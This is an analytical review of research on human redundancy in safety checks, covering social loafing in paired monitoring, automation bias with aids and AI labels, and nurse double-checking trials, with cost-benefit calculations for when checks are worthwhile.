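Cymek and colleagues, citing a 2005 theoretical framework by D. M. Clarke, say that redundancy improves safety less straightforwardly with people than with machine parts. Unlike two valves, two people know about each other, and each may adjust her effort to what she expects of the other. The second person therefore has to be able to do the whole check, and to do it about as thoroughly as if she were the only one checking. She also needs the time and standing to get a failure corrected.

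### What a check costs

Every check takes time that the operator could spend on something else, so she should make one only if the loss she expects it to prevent is greater than the value of that time. Let *p* be the chance that something is wrong, *d* the chance that the check will reveal it, *L* the loss that this would prevent, and *c* the value of the time the check takes. The check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

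Suppose one pump in 2,000 has a wrong setting, a nurse detects 90% of wrong settings, and each one she misses does $20,000 of harm. Her check prevents an expected loss of $9, so it is worth making if it takes $2 of her time. A second nurse who checks independently and detects the same share would prevent only another 90 cents of expected loss, so her $2 check isn't worth making. For a drug where a mistake would do $1 million of harm, the second check prevents an expected loss of $45 and is well worth the time. The same reasoning supports ISMP's advice to reserve double-checks for a few dangerous points.

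The calculation also gives each nurse a reason not to check, because her own check prevents only 90 cents of loss if she can rely on her colleague's. If both reason this way, neither checks. In a stable arrangement, each would check just often enough that her colleague gained nothing by checking more or less. With the same figures, two nurses in this arrangement would together miss about 5% of wrong settings, and three would miss about 10.5%, more than a single nurse who always checked would miss. *Redundancy and Reliability* reaches the same general result, that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. Real nurses don't usually calculate like this, and professional pride would lead many to check anyway.

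Someone who monitors a system must also decide how often to look. Suppose a pump develops a fault once in 1,000 hours on average, the fault causes $1,000 of harm an hour until somebody notices it, and each look costs $2 and always reveals the fault. If a nurse looks every *T* hours, a fault lasts *T*/2 hours on average. Her looks cost 2/*T* dollars an hour and the expected harm is *T*/2 dollars an hour, so the total is lowest when she looks every two hours. The best interval would fall to 15 minutes if harm built up 64 times as fast, and rise to 20 hours if the pump were 100 times as reliable.

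The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning to object to much of the research on complacency. They argued that when a system is very reliable, an operator may do best to look at it only rarely. To call an operator complacent, a researcher therefore has to establish how often the operator should have looked and show that she looked less often than that.

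The objection is a good one, but it relies on a failure rate that operators seldom know. A nurse who has used a type of pump for 300 hours without seeing a fault can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less often than about once in 100 hours. Her record is consistent with one fault in 1,000 hours or one in 100,000. It is weaker evidence if she has rarely checked the pump, because some faults may have gone unnoticed.

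In this example, trusting the pump too much wastes ten times as much money as trusting it too little. If the pump fails once in 1,000 hours but the nurse believes it fails once in 100,000, she checks it every 20 hours, and the total cost rises from $2 an hour to $10.10. If it fails once in 100,000 hours but she believes it fails once in 1,000, she checks it every two hours, and the cost rises from 20 cents an hour to $1.01. An operator who doesn't know the failure rate should therefore check more often than the pump's clean record seems to justify.

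A check often takes one person's time to protect someone else. A nurse spends scarce minutes on it, while the patient would bear most of the harm from a missed error. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who bypass safeguards, because they see finishing the work on time as certain and an accident as only possible. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. An employer may get more checks from these workers by making a check quicker than by telling them to be more careful.

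### When colleagues can see each other skip checks

The models so far assume that a worker's willingness to check depends only on the worker, or at most on the worker and a partner. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, uses a computer simulation to study what happens when people who use an AI system can see whether their colleagues check its answers. The simulation contains no data on real people.

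Each simulated worker repeatedly faces a task, which she can solve alone, or she can accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. She tends to choose whichever option looks best, given her own ability, how far she trusts the AI and how much effort each option takes. Verifying takes extra effort but shows her how good the answer was. If she accepts an answer unchecked, she gets a weaker and overly optimistic impression of its quality. A worker who stops checking therefore loses her best way of finding out that she should start again.

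Biswas then adds social proof, which means that an action seems more attractive when other people are visibly taking it. The more of a worker's colleagues used the AI unchecked in the previous round, the more appealing unchecked use becomes to her. In a simplified version with only two options, unchecked use and being careful, the share of people who use the AI unchecked settles where

*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*))

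Here *u* is that share, *s* is the strength of social proof, and *c* is the advantage of being careful when others have no influence. θ measures how decisively people choose the better option. When θ is low, they choose almost at random. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2.

The share *u* appears on both sides because people's behaviour depends on what they see others doing. With θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the equation has three solutions, at about 7%, 50% and 93%. The middle one is unstable because any small move away from it grows. Of two workplaces with identical staff and software, one could therefore end up with 7% of people using the AI unchecked and the other with 93%, depending on the share each started with.

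This can happen only if θ*s* is greater than 4. The two sides of the equation can be equal at more than one point only if the right-hand side rises faster than *u* somewhere. The curve σ has a maximum slope of 1/4, so the right-hand side can rise at most θ*s*/4 times as fast as *u*. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example, θ*s* is 6, but if the advantage of being careful rises from 0.3 to 0.4, only one solution remains, in which about 2% use the AI unchecked.

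The full simulation, with 400 workers and all three options, did not produce this split. Groups that began with high trust and groups that began with low trust reached the same outcome, even with θ*s* above 4. Biswas attributes this to differences between workers, chance, and the way the advantage of being careful keeps changing as workers learn. Checking declined smoothly as social proof grew stronger. Biswas points out that a gradual decline would be harder to notice in a real workplace than a sudden one.

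Social proof nevertheless had a large effect, raising the overreliance score from about 0.30 to about 0.51. The score counts 1 for each unchecked answer that is wrong and one half for each that is partly right, averaged over all the workers' decisions. At the strongest setting of social proof, workers verified the AI's answer in 0.2% of decisions, down from 29%.

Connecting the workers did not by itself raise overreliance. When they learned from each other's experience with the AI but were not inclined to copy each other, their levels of trust converged and the average barely changed. This held in random networks and in networks with a few very well-connected members. The exception was a network in which workers passed on opinions instead of experience. There, overreliance fell from about 0.30 to 0.27 if the best-connected workers began with low trust in the AI.

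Biswas also compared three remedies for overreliance in the setting where it was worst, with a poor AI system and hard tasks. Before any remedy, workers verified the AI's answer in 4% of decisions.

| Remedy | Overreliance score | Decisions in which workers verify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 4% |
| Make colleagues' checks visible | 0.00 | 100% |
| Weaken social proof for unchecked use to 60% of its strength | 0.39 | 17% |

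The third remedy, cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters, raised the verification rate to only 12%, because workers still felt pressure to do what their colleagues did.

The comparison favours visible checks more than it should. Biswas set their social influence at 1.0, more than three times the 0.3 assigned to visible unchecked use, and recovery was only partial at weaker settings. When Biswas varied the model's inputs within the same difficult setting, the burden of checking also affected overreliance the most, so the simulation gives little reason to neglect it. In a real workplace trial, researchers could show some teams when their colleagues verify an AI system's answers, then count how often those teams verify answers themselves.

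## Laboratory experiments on checking, alone and in pairs

Modelers have to assume how carefully people check, but researchers can measure it in laboratory experiments, both when people work alone with an automated aid and when they work in pairs.

### One person and a monitoring aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a computer task that resembled flying. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. If the student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

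Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18, so these events were easy to spot for anyone looking.

The aided students missed 2.44 of these six events, or 41%, so their accuracy was 59%, not the 65% given in the NASA report on the experiment. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which describes the version published in a journal in 1999, also gives a miss rate of 41%, against 3% for students without the aid. The 65% is probably the rate for the other kind of error, because the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which is 65%. The totals in the NASA report also support the 59% figure, since the columns below add up only if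 the aided students got 3.56 of the unannounced events right.

| Events | Average number right with the aid | Average number right without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | About 6 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid raised the overall score by five events in 100 because it was usually right. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how often it fails and how serious each error is. If the students had kept the same habits, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have lowered their overall score. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but on a real flight one unnoticed engine failure would be worse than a great many late radio calls.

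Excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors very well. On average, the students thought it was right about 82% of the time, but it was actually right 94% of the time. They all remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate, yet they followed about two of every three wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this feeling after the task, so it may have resulted from their reliance on the aid rather than caused it.

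### Looking without seeing

Skitka used her scenario studies to test whether people who follow a wrong instruction have overlooked the gauges or discounted them. In one, 70 students read about an aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose 18 times which engine to shut down, each time knowing how often the computer and the gauges were right. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges.

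The conclusion goes a little too far. Students in the scenario study read both pieces of information on a page, so they didn't have to look for either one, and they weren't steering with a joystick at the same time. The study shows that people can weigh a gauge reading sensibly once they have taken it in, but not whether they take it in when they glance at a gauge in the middle of other work.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people opened. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults for 42 of the students, and the other 14 diagnosed them on their own. The students with an aid could check its diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. They also had to record carbon dioxide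 levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed it. Among the 14 students without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Surprisingly, click records showed that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, as one would expect if they had noticed something odd, while those who followed the aid went through the readings at their normal speed.

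Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what such people had seen. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it. Six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, a failure Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of those four said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The remaining student remembered the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

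Five people are a small sample for a theory, and they may have misremembered. A student who had just accepted a diagnosis might have seen the low flow, dismissed it, and then recalled the reading that the diagnosis implied. However, only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall what they had checked. The click records also raise a problem for anyone who audits checks, because a log of opened screens would have shown a complete check for most of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment.

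### How experience with an aid changes checking

Operators usually work with automated aids that function correctly for months. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested the effects of such a run of success and of a single failure. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student then worked through either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

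Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. Trust in the aid among students who saw the early failure fell sharply afterward, then slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, so operators' stated trust in a system may be a poor guide to how they use it.

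The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one made no significant difference. Of the students who had seen no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. If each success made people a little more careless, more students should have followed it after the longer run, but the numbers are too small to show that carelessness fell. Even the longer sessions lasted only about two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects usually develop over months or years at work, and that they could not say how the shorter timescale had affected the results.

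People cut back on checking, but selectively. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while they kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. That looks more like learning the job than complacency. Students also completed fewer of the necessary steps when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to operate the system and watch how it responded. The drop was largest among those whose aid carried out the repairs itself.

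Skitka's students also worked with an aid that failed 12 times for each student, and they went on making errors, possibly because they seldom found out about them. In the life-support task, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, whereas in Skitka's flying task, a gauge that a student had missed quietly went back to normal. None of these experiments tested the effect of this difference directly, but it would matter for training. Both groups had heard in advance that their aid could be wrong, so a trainee may learn more from one failure that she is bound to notice than from a warning.

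### Physicians and wrong AI labels

Researchers now run similar experiments with AI advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of people working with automated recommendations. In two recent experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. Labels, supposedly from an AI system, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient had recovered.

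The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. But physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

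A wrong label of this kind can produce evidence that seems to support it. At the rates at which the physicians gave the drug, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover and about 48% of the "low" patients, only because more of the "high" patients had received it. A physician who only noticed which group was getting better would conclude that the AI was right. To test the label, she had to compare "high" and "low" patients who had all received the drug, and then those who had not.

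Even that comparison would not have been conclusive for a single physician. Each physician treated, on average, about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. With groups that small, recovery rates would differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six by chance alone. A physician who had good reason to believe in the AI system at the start could reasonably have kept some of that belief at the end. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether the system had been validated, and suggest that many probably assumed it had been.

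The physicians' decisions in the second experiment are harder to excuse in this way. Another 118 physicians treated 60 patients. The drug in this experiment had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it, but the physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero both times. Since 70% of untreated patients recovered, no drug could have raised the recovery rate by more than 30 percentage points.

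In both experiments, the rating for the "high" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by that figure and ignored the untreated patients. If so, telling them to "check the AI's output" would not have been specific enough. They would have needed to be told to compare the two groups, because the treated patients' results alone could not contradict the AI system.

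The experiments do not show that people defer to AI more than to other sources. In an earlier study by the same researchers, internet volunteers made the same mistakes when the labels were not explicitly attributed to an AI system. A label from a colleague or a laboratory might mislead physicians just as much. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of the system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. The task was also far simpler than medical practice, where physicians know the patient's history and can choose among several treatments. For these reasons, Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

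### Pairs in the flying task

Psychologists had reason to expect that a partner could either help or hurt. People often work harder on familiar tasks when somebody else is present, but they can also put in less effort when they share a task, which is called social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment on detecting brief flashes on a screen, in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

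She tested pairs with the same kind of flying task. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot worked through multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. All the crews had an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

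The crews also received different training. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group had to verify every instruction and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction from the aid.

Across all conditions, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either type of error. Crews taught about the errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 for crews told only that they had to verify and 3.84 for crews told that they could. No form of training reduced omission errors.

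The training helped students catch wrong instructions from the aid but not events the aid missed, perhaps because only an instruction reminded them to check. Even the best-trained crews followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The prompt appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so students may have learned to ignore it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later wrote that teams and people working alone were "equally likely" to make these errors. The experiment was too small to establish that. With 48 crews of each kind, the difference in average omission errors had to be at least about 0.7 to be statistically significant. If people alone really made 2.2 omission errors on average and pairs made 1.5, the second person would be preventing nearly a third of them, but the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

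However, if the two members of a pair had missed events independently, the pair would have made about 1.5 fewer omission errors than one person at these error rates, and the experiment should have detected a difference that large. The pairs therefore fell well short of that benefit, but they may have done somewhat better than a person alone.

It is also unclear why they fell short because, as Cymek and colleagues point out, Skitka did not measure how much each person monitored. The co-pilots may have loafed, or the multiplication may have distracted them. And because only the pilot could press the buttons, a co-pilot who saw a gauge turn red had to tell the pilot within ten seconds.

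### Counting checks in Berlin

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin built a task that records each person's checks separately. Domeinski and colleagues used an early version in 2007, and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel used another in their 2013 study, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. According to Cymek and colleagues, people in both studies who thought they had a partner checked less and had a higher risk of omission errors. Neither study compared a pair's combined checking with one person's. People working alone also checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

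In their own experiment, published in 2016, Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Participants calculated orders for chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a condition, such as high temperature, and its planned response. To check this fully, participants had to click on two readings, which took time from their other tasks. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon followed.

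Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner and heard that both of them would supervise the automated system, while each did the other two jobs alone. The partners sat side by side with a screen between them, and the researchers told them not to talk. The researchers also said that only the team's performance would count, so both partners would get credit if either detected a failure. The automated system did not fail in any of the 144 trials, because the researchers wanted participants to trust it.

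| Who was checking | Full cross-checks in 144 trials |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 |
| One partner in a pair | 84.56 |
| Both partners together, counting each trial once | 125.00 |
| Both partners together, if each had checked as often as a person alone and independently (calculated) | About 137 |

The drop from 112.28 to 84.56 was statistically significant and is good evidence of loafing. The difference between 112.28 and 125.00 was not significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing had fully offset the benefit of a partner. The averages suggest that it offset only about half. A partner who made full effort would have added about 25 checks. An actual partner added about 13, which reduced the number of unchecked trials from about 32 to 19.

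The figure of 13 checks is very uncertain. The range calculated from the published statistics runs from about six fewer checks than a person alone to 31 more, which includes both no benefit and the full benefit of a partner who never loafs. The true range is probably wider, because the published test seems to treat the results as 36 separate scores. Some of the 36 people worked in pairs, so this would count each pair's score twice.

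More worryingly, people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs clearly checked more for about the first eight minutes, but their lead then almost vanished. If these trends continued through a twelve-hour shift, a pair could end up checking less than one person, but the trends might just as well level off after an hour.

This experiment measured how often people looked, but it had no failures for them to find. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports two later experiments that included failures. Participants who shared the monitoring task and expected only a team result made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even together, the partners did no better than one person. A 25% drop cancels the benefit of a partner only if each person would catch nearly nine in ten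 failures alone. Either the participants were about that good, or the experiments were too small to reveal a modest advantage.

Other participants in the same experiments also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so the pairs now had an advantage. The researchers changed only this expectation. Loafing therefore seems to be much more a response to being unable to see whose effort counted than an unavoidable result of working in pairs.

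Such feedback would be harder to give at work, because a hospital would have to plant known errors or have somebody repeat a sample of each nurse's checks to score her. Having each nurse write down her results separately would take less work, but the Berlin experiments did not test whether that would be enough.

### From student pairs to working crews

The Berlin pairs differed from real crews in several ways, which do not all bias the results in the same direction. Two of these differences may make the experiments exaggerate loafing. A control-room operator could lose her job or her life if a plant overheated, so she has a stronger reason than a student to keep checking, whatever her partner does. The students were also told that only the team's result would count, whereas many workplaces also judge people individually.

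Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts can become complacent about machines too, so professional crews might do no better than students. The physicians in the drug experiments did poorly. But relying too much on a machine is different from relying too much on a colleague, and a profession might train its members well against only one of these.

Real partners also know each other, whereas the students had just met and had no evidence about whether their partner was any good. Someone who has watched a colleague catch every fault for ten years has a better reason to leave the checking to that colleague, and may loaf more. But someone who knows that a colleague is careless may check more than they would alone.

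The ban on talking is probably the most important difference. Partners who can talk might agree to check alternate chambers, splitting a single check between them. They could instead ask each other what they had looked at, which might expose a gap before it did harm. They could also tell each other that everything was fine. Skitka mentions no ban on talking, and her pairs still gained no detectable benefit, but she did not report what they said. So these experiments can isolate the effect of knowing that a partner exists, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when that partner speaks.

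### Inspecting after a robot

People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off* (Reynolds, 2023) describes an experiment in which Cymek and other Berlin researchers had 42 students look for defects in blurred pictures of circuit boards. The students used a mouse to move a sharpening tool over the pictures, so the researchers could record how much of each board they inspected. Some students worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected, with red marks near the possible defects.

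The two groups uncovered similar areas and spent similar amounts of time searching, but students working alone found about four in five defects, while those who followed the robot found about three in five. Both groups said they had tried hard, done a good job and felt responsible for the result. Asking the students would therefore not have revealed the difference, and timing them or tracking the mouse would have revealed little. This resembles the life-support experiment, where people opened the right readings without taking them in. If partners in the chemical-plant task did the same, a count of their clicks would understate how much they loafed.

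Reynolds reports the result as social loafing, but the marks could have caused some of the effect. They showed the student where the robot had reported defects, as a colleague does in a primed check, and so may have drawn her eyes away from the rest of the board. She might have missed the same defects even if the marks had been printed on the picture with no mention of a robot. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell some students that a robot had already inspected the boards but hide its marks. If those students still found fewer defects than students working alone, the cause would be the belief that the boards had already been inspected. If they found just as many, a factory could keep the robot and hide its marks until the human inspector had finished.

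## Simulation trials with working nurses and pilots

A student who has just learned a task may check it differently from someone who has done it for years, so researchers bring working nurses or pilots into a mock ward or cockpit, plant errors and count how many the nurses or pilots catch.

### 82 nurses, alone and in pairs

In March 2026, *BMJ Quality & Safety* published a randomised trial of independent double-checks, led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University in Sydney. Eighty-two nurses from two paediatric hospitals worked in pairs, in 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with a single check and others with an independent double-check. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and which medicines went with each. Because the same nurses used both methods, a difference in results can't be due to one group having better nurses.

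The sessions covered 1,160 doses and gave the nurses 640 chances to detect an error.

| Nurses | Errors found by single checks | Errors found by independent double-checks | Expected from two such nurses with independent misses and full effort (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' clinical experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

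The double-checks found 17% more errors than the single checks, or 11% more after statistical adjustment, with a 95% range of 1% to 21%. Out of every 100 errors, single checks missed about 34 and double-checks about 22, while two independent nurses making full effort would have missed only 11. Loafing, shared blind spots, or errors that everyone found hard could explain why the double-checks missed more than that.

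Only the experienced nurses showed a significant gain, and they achieved most of the gain possible. For early-career nurses, the adjusted range runs from 14% fewer errors found to 11% more, so a small benefit remains possible. The two groups probably do differ, because their ranges only just touch, and a rough calculation from those ranges puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance below one in 100. A significant gain in only one group would not be enough to show this. The researchers could not assign experience at random, so something that goes with it, such as seniority, may be the real cause of the difference.

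More surprisingly, early-career nurses were better than experienced ones at checking alone. Perhaps they still followed every step they had been taught, while experienced nurses read familiar labels at a glance. If so, double-checking may have helped experienced nurses partly by making them follow each step. Researchers could test this by having experienced nurses follow the same formal procedure without a partner.

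### Loafing by the nurse who checks first

The researchers measured social loafing by comparing the number of errors a nurse found when she checked alone with the number she found as the first checker in a pair. She does the same work in both cases, but in a pair she knows a colleague will check after her. The second checker's score would be harder to interpret, because the first checker may already have corrected the easier errors.

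Early-career nurses found 26% more errors alone than as first checkers, which means they found about 21% fewer when someone else was going to check. That is close to the 25% drop in the Berlin experiments. If they found 73% of errors alone, they would have found about 58% as first checkers. A second nurse who caught 58% of the remaining errors would have brought the pair to 82%, but the pairs found only 67%. By this estimate, the second nurse caught only about a fifth of what the first had missed, so loafing by first checkers explains only part of the poor result. The second checkers may have loafed too, or neither nurse may have recognised some of the errors.

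Loafing may not explain the whole drop, because formal double-checking was also unfamiliar to the nurses. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article for a hospital trade magazine, Westbrook (2026) reports that nurses overwhelmingly thought independent double-checks were not feasible on busy wards and did not reflect their normal practice. A nurse concentrating on a new procedure may have less attention left for the medicine.

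Westbrook argues for ending mandatory double-checks and states that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. Pairs actually found more errors, though a reader could easily take the statement to mean they found fewer. The figure presumably describes each nurse's own performance, which can fall while the pair's combined performance rises.

Her argument about time is stronger. An independent double-check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, with a range of two to eight minutes. If one set in 100 contained an error, a hospital with the trial's detection rates would spend more than 70 hours on second checks for each additional error it caught. If one set in ten contained an error, it would spend about seven hours. Seventy hours might be reasonable for a drug that can stop a child's breathing, but would be hard to justify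 for vitamin drops. The trial's published conclusion is that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal strategy, which is a narrower claim than that it should be abolished.

### What a mock ward leaves out

The nurses in the trial had more than one chance to detect an error for every two doses. People who keep finding errors expect more of them, but a nurse on a ward may give medicines for days without finding any. The trial's detection rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on a ward. It is harder to tell whether the trial exaggerates the benefit of a second nurse. Frequent errors may have made partners more alert than usual, but they may also have made nurses checking alone more careful, which would leave fewer errors for a partner to catch.

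The researchers also chose which errors to plant, so the 77.7% applies to their mixture. A ward with more of the errors that pairs tend to miss would do worse. The percentage counts every error equally, although a tenfold overdose of morphine matters far more than most other mistakes. The trial involved no real patients, so the researchers could not measure harm.

The nurses in the trial checked independently because the researchers had asked them to, whereas nurses on a Sydney children's ward almost never did. The trial therefore estimates what the procedure can achieve when nurses follow it, and a hospital that only writes the procedure into its policy should expect less. People skip steps even in simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff looked for hazards in a simulation of giving an opioid and completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half of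 them checked the dose, which was the item completed most often.

Researchers in Britain plan to test single-checking on real patients. According to Halligan (2025), their five-year programme began in January 2025 and will first develop a procedure for one person to check medicines safely. The researchers will then run a cluster waitlist trial, in which whole groups, such as wards, adopt the procedure at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. They want to learn whether fewer double-checks would save money without harming more patients. Earlier research can't answer that question, because none of the 13 studies reviewed in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* investigated whether double-checking changed the amount of harm from medicines.

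### Wrong vials and wrong doses

A second nurse helps more with some errors than with others. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to use single checks or double-checks, and planted a wrong vial and a wrong dose. ISMP gives the results:

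| Error | Found with a single check | Found with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

The second nurse caught 46 more of every 100 wrong vials, but only 24 more of every 100 wrong doses. Although this nearly quadrupled the share of wrong doses found, a larger proportional gain than for vials, two-thirds of them were still missed.

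Pfeiffer and colleagues classify the dosing error as a mistake in the prescription, which takes critical thinking to find. A nurse can catch a wrong vial just by comparing its label with the order. But to notice that a 60 kg patient's dose was calculated for someone of 100 kg, she has to know how much of the drug to give per kilogram and calculate the dose herself.

Pairs in this trial did better than they would have if the two nurses' misses were independent. In that case, two nurses who each find 54% of wrong vials would together find 79%, and two who each find 9% of wrong doses would find 17%. Perhaps the nurses took more care because they had a partner, or helped each other by talking. But the trial was small, and the result may be due to chance. If about half of the pairs were in each group, 9% corresponds to two pairs and 33% to seven. If double-checking made no difference, chance would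 still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in 18. In their commentary on the trial, *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, Berdot and Sabatier asked for new studies with more statistical power.

### Checking a pump's settings

ISMP relies on a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues for its advice to list exact items on a checklist. Ten chemotherapy nurses second-checked portable infusion pumps that another nurse, played by an actor, had programmed. They also had their own patients to look after, and other actors interrupted them. Each nurse checked seven pumps with her unit's existing checklist and seven with a new one.

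| Error | Found with the existing checklist | Found with the new checklist | What the new checklist changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 | Put the items in the same order as the pump's screens |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Added an item for comparing the armband with the drug label |
| Label does not match the order | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | Nothing |
| Order unsuitable for the patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Added a general reminder to stop and think |

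The item about the armband helped by far the most. The existing form already had an instruction at the top to check the armband, but White and colleagues had noticed that nurses on the unit did not routinely do it. Turning the instruction into a checklist item raised detection from 15% to 80%. Nurses took no longer to complete the new checklist, even though they now had to walk to the bedside.

The reminder to think had no effect on the nurses' ability to recognise an unsuitable order. This is a problem for ISMP, which also wants both checkers to ask whether a drug and its dose suit the patient. A more specific item, such as the maximum dose of each drug for a patient of a given size, might have worked better, but White and colleagues did not test one. They suggested separating judgments about suitability from the routine comparisons, because it may be unrealistic to expect a nurse to switch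 between them in the middle of a list.

White and colleagues also tried to make the check more independent. Under the existing procedure, the second nurse was supposed to copy the settings from the pump before looking at the label or the order. In practice she looked at all three for each item, because the checklist began with the total dose and the duration, which the pump did not display. The new checklist began with the items on the pump's screens so that she could copy them without knowing what to expect, but she found no more of the wrong settings than with the old one.

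White and colleagues concluded that they had only moved the expectation to a later step. A nurse who has just copied "100" from the pump expects to see 100 on the prescription, and may read it there even if the prescription is for 10. Calculating the rate from the order before looking at the pump would avoid this, because she would have her own answer to compare with the display. The existing checklist, at 90%, may also have left too little room for improvement to show up in a test of ten nurses.

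A simulation with planted errors can also reveal a kind of error that both members of a pair tend to miss. Suppose that pairs of nurses find 28 of 32 errors in programming a pump, and that three of the four they miss are the same mistake, a dose entered in milligrams instead of micrograms. If eight of the 32 planted errors were unit mistakes like this, and they were no harder to spot than the rest, they would make up three or more of the four misses only about 4% of the time. Something about that error, perhaps how the screen displays the unit, is probably misleading both nurses in a pair.

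A microgram is a thousandth of a milligram, so mistakes with this unit can be very large. Pairs were worst at catching these mistakes, so the overall detection rate of 87.5% would falsely reassure a hospital that often gave drugs in micrograms. Redesigning the screen would make more sense than adding a third checker.

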